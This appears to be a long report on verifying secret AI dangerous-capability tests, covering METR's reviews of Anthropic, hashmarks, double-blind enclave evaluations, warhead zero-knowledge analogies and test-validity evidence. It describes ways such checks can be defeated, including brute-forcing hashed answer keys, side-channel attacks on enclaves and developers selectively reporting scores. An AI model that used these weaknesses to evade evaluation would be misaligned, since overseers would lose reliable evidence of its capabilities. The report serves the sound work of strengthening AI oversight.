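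Published reviews of this kind are rare. METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or of sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. For the earliest, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's work on sabotage among the first audits to reach even their lowest level. METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. After the May review, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and, in November, a second review of the section on automated research.

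None of the five dealt with weapons, and they mainly assessed written arguments rather than individual test questions. Even less outside review is on record for chemical and biological tests. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 criticised Anthropic for disclosing no third-party check of its claims in that area. Government institutes and specialist firms may well criticise developers' questions in private, but nobody appears to have published a count of validity reviews. There is also no well-known case in which an outsider read a developer's secret weapons questions and publicly reported whether they measured the right thing. STREAM gives developers a reason to ask for such a review, because an independent body's attestation can replace details they withhold.

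### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

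The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns the speed of AI progress rather than weapons, but it is a useful example because METR saw far more than it could publish. According to a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

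Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

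The main evidence still available to readers is an index that combines many benchmark scores. On that index, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could defend any conclusion from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration. METR had more evidence when it settled on about two, but readers cannot check how it reached that figure.

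Outsiders are also trusting METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Two honest experts could therefore have seen the same material and chosen different numbers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had distinguished between these two kinds of trust a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants those scientists to see enough evidence to form their own view on difficult scientific questions.

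METR's review was still useful, particularly where it differed from Anthropic's public account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was worded less confidently, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without a reviewer who had access to the private report, the public would probably not have learned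 that the published wording was more confident than the private analysis.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's own team had not expected so much acceleration. If so, the team was not just confirming what it already believed. He regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks was redacted but thinks the report was worth accepting the redactions. He also suggests that Congress should obtain the full version, which would let elected officials assess the evidence themselves.

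A reviewer of a weapons test might be able to publish more than METR did, because at Anthropic the numbers were often the secret. A virologist who had read all 33 Deloitte questions could report, for example, that 25 asked for single facts and that two answers in the key were wrong, without revealing any of the questions. Outsiders would still have to trust the virologist's reading, but they would know the exact criticism and could ask Anthropic to respond.

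How much outsiders should trust a favourable review depends on how often the reviewer approves flawed tests. Suppose that half of all secret tests are sound. If a strict reviewer approves 95% of the sound tests and 20% of the flawed ones, an approved test has an 83% chance of being sound. If a lenient reviewer also approves 95% of the sound tests but 60% of the flawed ones, the chance is only 61%, compared with 50% before the review. Cotra argues that publishing evidence and methods lets outsiders judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. METR's rejection of Anthropic's survey evidence in May therefore makes METR's approvals more credible.

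### Payment, access and the small circle of experts

Critics of paid reviews can point to financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below that level because there are few frontier developers.

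Some evaluators already avoid or limit payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover its costs in some cases and takes nothing in others, and it discloses which. Evaluators that refuse payment need other funding. Because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too small, a proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would then not depend on any single company, but the companies could collectively favour undemanding evaluators unless someone else decided who received the money.

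A dispute over a mathematics test shows how a developer's funding and access can damage a test's reputation even without proof of misuse. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly secret to prevent contamination. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding the next month, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open.

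Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but readers who had assumed that no developer had access to the test now had to rely on a private promise from the company with the record score. Under its rules, SecureBio must disclose funding, withhold solutions and keep a set of questions from everyone else, which addresses much of this problem. It has also promised to state in future which tests are private, shared with collaborators or public.

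Evaluators who take no money still need the developer's permission for access. METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and readers know about the cancellation only because METR disclosed it.

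Anthropic's control over what METR could publish varied a good deal within about ten weeks. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final version. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers how much the redactions affected its findings. Readers need to know these terms even when a published review contains no redactions, because an unfavourable review that a company vetoes never appears.

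Brundage and colleagues would make the terms standard and public, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may, if a company refuses access without good reason. That would weaken a developer's incentive to hide a bad test. It works only if regulators or customers expect an audit, because otherwise a company can decline one. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to complement its member firms' internal work "where appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to the firms.

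Few people are qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit. They propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People also move between evaluators and AI companies. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

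Disclosing shareholdings and job offers does not address the assumptions that some biosecurity researchers believe people in their field share. Brundage and colleagues want a larger and more varied pool of auditors, in which specialist firms, universities and civil society groups combine their skills. At their highest level of assurance, several independently selected teams would examine the same company. For a weapons test, using several teams helps only if they start from different threat models.

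### A reviewer chosen by the critics

A critic can be allowed to choose the expert who reviews a secret test, as in the US labour dispute behind *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1979. An electricity company used aptitude tests to fill skilled jobs at a power plant. Employees in the union's bargaining unit failed to reach the required score, and the jobs went to people from outside the unit. The union wanted to see the questions and answer sheets so that it could contest the result. The company gave it studies of the tests' validity but refused to hand over the tests themselves, because a leak would make them useless for future applicants. It offered instead to show them to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union.

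The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, nevertheless ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, with limits on how the union could use them. The Supreme Court set that order aside because it did too little to protect the tests' secrecy.

Detroit Edison's offer to let its opponent choose the reader would carry over well to dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic chose METR and SecureBio itself, but a developer could invite a group that doubts its weapons test to nominate a virologist, who would pass a security check, sign a confidentiality agreement and read the questions, the answer key and the rubric. Vetting would matter more than it did for an aptitude test because a leak could do more harm, and the developer would need some right to reject an unsafe nominee. If it had to give its reasons to a government institute, it could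 not easily use that right to exclude a critic. The group would still not see the questions, but someone it had reason to trust would tell it whether the test was valid.

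## Running secret tests on secret models with hashing and secure hardware

Confidential review depends on promises. A virologist who reads a developer's secret questions promises not to share them, and a developer that runs an outside evaluator's questions promises not to keep them. Cryptography and specialised hardware can replace some of these promises with technical checks.

An evaluator normally tests a proprietary model by sending questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them. Some developers offer not to store what customers send, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether this offer covers outside evaluations or whether an evaluator could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private"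 set of questions and held back the fully private ones.

The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines. This is easy with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. But developers of proprietary models guard their weights closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so it could keep a test secret.

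### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne define this conflict with sets. Let M be the model's owner and E the evaluator. P_M is the information that the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same sets with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

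The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ∅ is the empty set. In plain words, the evaluator and the owner each need at least one thing that the other wants to hide.

An evaluator testing a model's knowledge of weapons wants a version without safeguards, because refusals would hide that knowledge. The evaluator may also want to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, which makes scores more precise without repeated runs. Developers have reasons to withhold both, because a version without safeguards could do harm if it leaked, and outsiders can use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

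Keeping the questions secret from the developer is also difficult, though its model can answer them without the developer knowing what they are. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and protecting the model from theft. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which would reveal the questions.

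Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, which suggests that one side may be able to prove a fact about its secret without revealing the secret. For example, a developer could give each version of a model an arbitrary serial number. The number would not reveal the model's design, but it could help an evaluator confirm that customers were using the version it had tested.

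A neutral intermediary with access to both the secret model and the secret tests could also solve the problem. NIST plays this role in its AITE programme, where it runs developers' models on other organisations' unpublished data. But the developer has to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides have to trust the intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues also discuss cryptographic and hardware methods, and note that most earlier proposals protected the developer's secrets but neglected the evaluator's. Evaluators have had little power to insist on protection for their tests, because outside evaluations were voluntary and developers could refuse terms they disliked.

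### Publishing the answers as hashes

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing a test of weapons knowledge without its answers. The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody has a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them. When a user logs in, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

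To make a hashmark, several experts write questions with short answers and hash the answers on their own computers. An auditor collects the questions and hashes but never sees an answer in plain text. The auditor then sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too, or send a blank if they are unsure. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree, and publishes the rest in plain text, with the answers only as hashes. A developer can then test its model by hashing the model's answers in the same way and counting the matches.

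The second round of answers checks the answer key without making it public, but it will not catch a misconception that all the experts share. It also removes questions that only one expert can answer, which may include the most specialised ones.

An attacker cannot reverse a hash but can hash one possible answer after another until a result matches the published hash. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. He also has the experts mix the text of the question into each hash, so that an attacker has to start again for every question. With the settings he suggests, one processor core of an ordinary computer in 2023 could try about one answer a minute. The table gives the time one processor needs to try every possible answer, at that speed and at a faster one.

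| Number of possible answers | One second per guess | One minute per guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (a multiple-choice question) | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 118 (the chemical elements) | 2 minutes | 2 hours |
| 1 million | 11.6 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 billion | 31.7 years | 1,900 years |

On average, an attacker would find the answer in half the time shown. Using a thousand processors would cut the time for a million guesses to about 17 minutes at one second each, or 17 hours at one minute each. Slower hashing also slows scoring for honest users. At one minute per answer, one processor would need almost three days to score a test of 4,000 questions.

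Language models make guessing much more efficient, because an attacker can start with a model's most likely answers. Claude Opus 4 did much better on SecureBio's "creative biology" questions when only the best of 30 attempts counted. An attacker could not have told which attempt was best, but could do so on a similar test whose answers were published as hashes. Checking 30 attempts at one question would take half an hour, even if each check took a minute.

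Bricman recognises this weakness, and his only defence is to make each guess slow. He replies that the aim is to make the search less attractive than other ways of getting the knowledge, and that a model which finds the answer in a few attempts already partly knew it. That is fair, but knowing which of 30 answers is correct may be the part an attacker lacks.

He also considered hiding which answers were right and revealing only the total. An attacker could get around this by changing one answer and running the check again. If the total fell, the original answer was correct.

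Hashing also limits what a test can measure. If a question asks for the element with atomic number 74 and the experts hashed "tungsten", a model that answers "wolfram", another name for the same element, gets no credit, because the two words have unrelated hashes. Hashing cannot be used to grade free-form answers, since no two experts would word a laboratory plan identically. Converting the 33 Deloitte questions, which experts marked by hand against rubrics, into a hashmark would have changed what they tested.

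A hashmark's questions remain public, so they can still create an attention hazard. Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions as false leads, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only ten of 100 questions concern serious dangers, a model could score 90% while missing all ten, or score 10% by answering only those ten correctly. He thinks both cases are extremely unlikely, though smaller distortions of the same kind would be more common.

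A hashmark also does not stop a developer from lying about its model's score. Bricman writes that it helps only people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do. That is a serious limitation for a sceptical outsider. Hashmarks could still be useful for a narrow set of questions with short, obscure answers, if the questions are safe to publish and someone other than the developer runs the test.

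### How a double-blind evaluation works

Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a method that hides the questions as well as the answers. They call it double-blind evaluation because the developer never sees the test and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. The test and the weights both go into a secure enclave, a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

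The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip makes a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so a technician who removed the memory chips would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.

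Encrypted memory does little to protect secrets if the software inside sends them out, so users check what software is running through hardware attestation. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, from the low-level startup code to the application. The chip then signs a report of these hashes. Users send their data only if every hash matches that of the software they expect. They also include a new random number in each request for a report, and the enclave has to put this number in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

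The hashes are useful only if users know what the matching software does. Double-blind evaluation therefore relies on reproducible builds. Developers publish the software's source code and a build process that gives everyone who compiles it an identical file, with the same hash. An expert can then read the source, compile it and confirm that the enclave is running exactly that program. The lowest layers are an exception, because chip makers such as Intel and AMD keep the code for those layers secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because users have to trust the manufacturer's signatures anyway.

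This protects one user from the machine's owner, but an evaluation involves two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain how this can work using a standard puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes both. Each checks that the enclave is running this program before sending a number.

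Unlike the millionaires, an AI developer and an evaluator often can't both read the whole program, because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for analysing answers may contain trade secrets. Double-blind evaluation lets each side redact parts of its code. A separate tool checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as ordinary arithmetic. The evaluator can then approve code it cannot fully read, because none of the listed functions can send its questions over a network.

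In practice, an evaluation goes through these steps:

1. The two sides agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Both sides request an attestation report and check the software.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy model or dummy test, so that the other can write code that will work with the real one.
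4. Each side uploads its real model or test over an encrypted connection, along with its code.
5. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves or rejects the run.
6. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side they chose beforehand, or to both.

Because every run needs the evaluator's approval, a developer cannot secretly run many versions of a model on the hidden test and report only the best result. Such selective reporting has happened on a public ranking site, where Meta tested 27 private models before releasing Llama 4, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). In a weapons test, a developer might be tempted to look for the version with the lowest score, but the evaluator would at least know how many versions had taken the test.

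### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilots

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinates these evaluations. In 2024 it ran a small trial with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and that five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher writing the evaluation could see the model's architecture, so the trial did not hide everything a developer would want to hide.

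Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent most of the rest writing and approving the code. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but nobody had a strong reason to refuse approval because nothing secret was at stake.

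The first evaluations with real secrets took place in 2026, and the participants announced them on 27 August. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The first evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit institute led by Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then used a private set of prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

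AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment and gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numerical results. Trask and colleagues describe the method but give no scores for the model. The public therefore learned that a double-blind evaluation is feasible, but not how safe Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is.

AILuminate also differs from a dangerous-capability evaluation in that it checks whether a model's answers break safety rules, so a refusal counts in the model's favour. A test of weapons knowledge would normally use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The method doesn't rule this out, and developers might share such a version more readily if it never left the enclave.

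Trask and colleagues report three gaps between the pilots and their design. Gemini's software contained Google's own code, and rewriting it with public components would have been too much work. As a result, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and the tool could not check all the hidden parts against the agreed list, limits that AVERI knew about and accepted.

The operating system in the enclave was not fully reproducible either. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so an outsider who compiles the same source cannot get the same file. An evaluator can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google announced, but cannot independently confirm that this version was built from the published source.

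Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the general design, a cloud company could read the secrets only by colluding with the chip maker. Here Google owned the model being tested, the cloud it ran in and the service that verified the enclave. Google could not see the test prompts without abusing its own code or services, so the claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is too strong. Nothing suggests that Google did abuse them, but the method was meant to remove the need to trust Google.

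Most public information about the pilots comes from the organisations that took part. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google among PySyft's early funders. But the authors disclosed all three weaknesses themselves, and each has a plausible remedy. One is to rent the enclave from a cloud company other than the model's developer, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft. The developer would have to put its encrypted weights on another company's machines, but enclaves are designed for this.

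The hardware is a further risk. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a related way to run safety tests in enclaves, lists several kinds of published attack, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes. When someone discovers a flaw, users can refuse to trust the affected software, but this does not protect questions that have already leaked. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments. Hardware security matters a great deal for an answer key on biological weapons, but hardly at all for the AILuminate prompts.

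The pilots used a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many working together. Linking processors creates more opportunities for leaks, because the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model. Computing overhead is a smaller obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% from NVIDIA, which makes the processor, and say that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

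In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, model or test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one possible reason for confidentiality and says the research will inform voluntary standards. Its examples of what to measure are effects on workers and productivity, and it does not mention weapons tests. New laws may increase demand for secure evaluations. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission annual independent audits, and the auditors will need secure access to the models.

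### What a sealed run proves

If the hardware and software work as intended, a double-blind run is strong evidence that the agreed program ran on the model and questions the two sides uploaded, and that nobody altered the output. The developer therefore cannot credibly claim that the evaluator invented a bad result. The evaluator also need not worry that the developer saw the questions in an earlier test and trained the model on them.

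Scher and Thiergart distinguish making an evaluation secure from making it effective, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They regard security as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, but effectiveness as a long-term scientific effort. An enclave helps only with security. Suppose six of the 40 answers in a secret key are wrong. A model that knows every correct answer would score 34 out of 40, or 85%. Attestation could confirm that the agreed program calculated this score, but the score would still understate the model's ability. Attestation also wouldn't reveal the problem if all 40 answers were correct but the questions tested facts that attackers can easily look up.

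In AVERI's pilot, people graded the decrypted answers outside the protected run, so anyone relying on the grades would have to trust the graders. An evaluator could instead put an automated grader in the enclave and prove which grader it used, but this would not remove the grader's biases.

Attestation alone also does not show that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest hashing a model's weights during the evaluation and again when the developer deploys it. Matching hashes would show that the two models were the same. However, developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and even a tiny change produces a different hash. They therefore also discuss tamper-resistant records that could show that one model is a slightly modified version of another, though these are not yet secure enough.

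Elicitation is harder to fit into the procedure because both sides approve the code before it runs. That suits a fixed list of questions, but good testers often change their approach after seeing the first answers, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. An enclave could allow this if the two sides agreed in advance on what code the tester may run and what the tester may learn. Scher and Thiergart suggest that human inspectors in a data centre both sides trust may be better for such work.

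Hiding the questions from the developer also removes a critic who knows the model well. When METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff saw the details of the approach only in the final report. They then realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour. A developer could also point out mistakes in the test, though it is less likely to complain about a test that is too easy to pass.

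Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that evaluators could get much of the same benefit if developers gave them more access and information. They also argue that independence justifies the effort of rediscovering what the developer already knows. This answers the point about elicitation better than the point about errors, because more information about a model does not help an evaluator notice a wrong answer in its own answer key.

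If the evaluator made the dummy test in the third step from realistic but harmless questions, the developer could still object to the format, the time limit or the tools before the real run. Somebody else would have to check the real questions for errors, because the developer would not have seen them.

With this method, the evaluator could still show the questions to an independent expert. If the approved program printed a hash of the question file, the expert could hash the file they had read and confirm that the same questions produced the score. This would stop an evaluator from having a good set of questions reviewed and then running a worse one.

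### Warhead inspection and the missing template

Arms control has a similar problem. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a nuclear warhead, inspectors need to confirm that the warhead is real, but the country will not let them learn how it works. Earlier proposals used electronic instruments that measured the warhead and displayed only whether it passed. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) notes that either side might tamper with such instruments or use them to spy, and proposes a method that never records the secret. The method is named after the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing anything else.

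The inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead, or template, that they already accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each one and makes bubbles in an array of detectors behind it. The number of bubbles at each point would normally form a picture of the warhead's interior, so the host country secretly fills the detectors beforehand with the negative of the picture it expects.

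Suppose 3,200 bubbles would form at one point behind the template, and the agreed total is 5,000. The host puts in the missing 1,800 beforehand and makes up the difference at every other point too. A genuine warhead then brings the total at each point to about 5,000, so the inspectors see a uniform image. If someone has removed material from the warhead, more neutrons pass through and the total at the first point might rise to 5,400.

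The host could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors to match a fake, so the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. Half the time, the rigged set is behind the genuine warhead and produces a visible mismatch. Glaser (2015) puts the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

The 2014 paper relied on calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then demonstrated the technique on physical objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, confirming that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a different physical method in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, but that method also compares a warhead with "a previously authenticated template".

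These methods prove that two objects match, so a fake will pass every round if the template is an identical fake. Inspectors might avoid this by choosing the template at random from missiles in active service. The host has reason to keep real warheads on those missiles because it relies on them to deter its enemies.

The comparison with warheads works for an AI model if the template is the version that customers use. The developer has commercial reasons to keep that version working well, and matching hashes can show that the evaluator tested that same version.

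A template for a test is much harder to identify. An evaluator could check whether models get similar scores on a new secret test and an older one, but this helps only if there are good grounds for trusting the older test, and no one depends on a set of questions about pathogens the way a country depends on its missiles. The two tests might agree perfectly because both measure recall of textbook facts. Success at practical work would make a better template. If people or models with high scores on the secret questions also did well at a harmless laboratory task resembling the dangerous one, the scores would be stronger evidence of dangerous capability. Checking this would take weeks of experiments with people and materials, and researchers would still have to argue that the two tasks were similar enough.

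Arms controllers who lack a template can instead check general properties of the object. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) calls this the attribute approach. Inspectors have preferred it so far because it can avoid using a classified reference object, although it misses some kinds of cheating. Reporting standards such as STREAM take a similar approach to AI tests by covering who wrote the questions, whether anyone checked the answer key and how human experts scored. Like a carefully made fake warhead, a bad test can still have all the right attributes.

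## Which validity claims can be checked without seeing the questions

Evaluators can often publish a test's scores while keeping its questions secret, and patterns in those scores can give outsiders stronger evidence about the test's validity than its documented attributes do. Exam designers have worked out which kinds of evidence support which claims about a test. Their standard guide in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and measurement (NCME).

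The 2014 edition defines validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular use of the scores. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, a set of virology questions might rank AI models well but be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

### Five sources of validity evidence

The guide names five sources of evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other measures, and the consequences of testing. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) lists the data each one requires in educational and psychological testing. The table adapts that list to a weapons-capability test with secret questions.

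| Source of evidence | Least information needed | Who must hold it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The items and the threat model | Expert readers | Ratings of relevance and coverage, without the text |
| Response processes | The items and the raw answers | The evaluator, or a reviewer with access to both | How well a model scores by using shortcuts |
| Internal structure | Scores per item, with topic labels but no text | A statistician working with the evaluator | Scores by topic; the number of suspicious items |
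| Relations to other measures | Totals on this test and on another measure | Anyone, once the totals are public | Everything |
| Consequences | Totals, thresholds and the decisions that followed | Anyone, if the developer publishes them | Whether the developer acted on the result |

For evidence from content, experts compare the items with a description of what the test should measure. In one of Sireci and Benítez's examples, teachers rated how well 1,370 items from a reading test for adults matched their objectives, on a scale from one to six. About 73% had a median rating of at least four, and the test's makers marked the rest for revision or removal. The published summary contains no test items, so the makers of a weapons test could publish a similar one. Readers can also check the arithmetic in such a summary. The counts in the reading test's summary add up to 1,438 rather than 1,370,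 but nobody can tell why without the underlying ratings.

Response processes are how test-takers arrive at their answers. Interviewers who asked Spanish and Dutch people how important family was to them found that the Dutch word for family covers only the household, while the Spanish one includes more distant relatives. The two groups' answers were therefore not comparable. An AI model may pick the right option because of a clue in the wording, without any knowledge of the laboratory problem. Someone with the items can test for this by giving the model only the answer options, without the question. If the model still does well, its score is weak evidence of such knowledge.

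Internal structure concerns whether scores on different items fit together as the test's design predicts. A statistician can study this using the scores for numbered items, without seeing their text. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) start from the common assumption that an average score summarises a model's ability. If so, the statistics for each item should fall within a predictable range, and an item outside that range may be faulty. Across nine public benchmarks, experts found faults in up to 84% of the items that the method flagged.

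That figure does not show how many faulty items the method missed. The wrongly keyed question on the preliminary SAT, which statistics could not detect, suggests that the method would miss some. The assumption of a single ability may also fail for a test that deliberately mixes laboratory skill with planning, causing the method to flag sound items. Statistics can reduce the number of items an expert has to read, but an expert still has to read the ones that are flagged.

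Researchers need only total scores to study how a test relates to other measures. Sireci and Benítez describe 178 students who took two reading tests and two mathematics tests. Scores on the two reading tests correlated at 0.73 and scores on the two mathematics tests at 0.67, but the correlations between reading and mathematics were only 0.45 to 0.50. The lower correlations matter as much as the higher ones because they show that the tests were not just measuring how good the students were at exams.

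That comparison is often missing for AI models. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports that 11 models' scores on a test of writing laboratory protocols correlated with their general reasoning ability. A good test of biological skill would probably produce that result, but so would a test that measured only general reasoning. The evidence that a weapons test is valid would be stronger if its scores predicted success at a harmless laboratory task better than they predicted mathematics scores.

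Sireci and Benítez include consequences in validity because the decisions based on scores are what affect people, though some scholars argue that consequences are not part of validity. For a weapons test, outsiders would want to know whether the developer added safeguards when a model crossed the threshold. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends deriving the threshold from the threat model and setting it while designing the test. Experts should then find it easy to agree on whether a result crosses it. Outsiders can check most of this from a developer's public statements. They cannot easily check whether a reassuring result was correct, because biological attacks are so rare that a year without one proves little.

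### Sampling, agreement and intervals

Reviewers and evaluators can publish some useful numbers about a secret test without helping an attacker. Readers can check the three examples below by hand or with a spreadsheet.

Suppose a reviewer draws 30 items at random from a secret test of 200, reads them and finds none flawed. If the test contained 17 flawed items, the chance of missing all of them would be

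(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (154/184) ≈ 5.6%.

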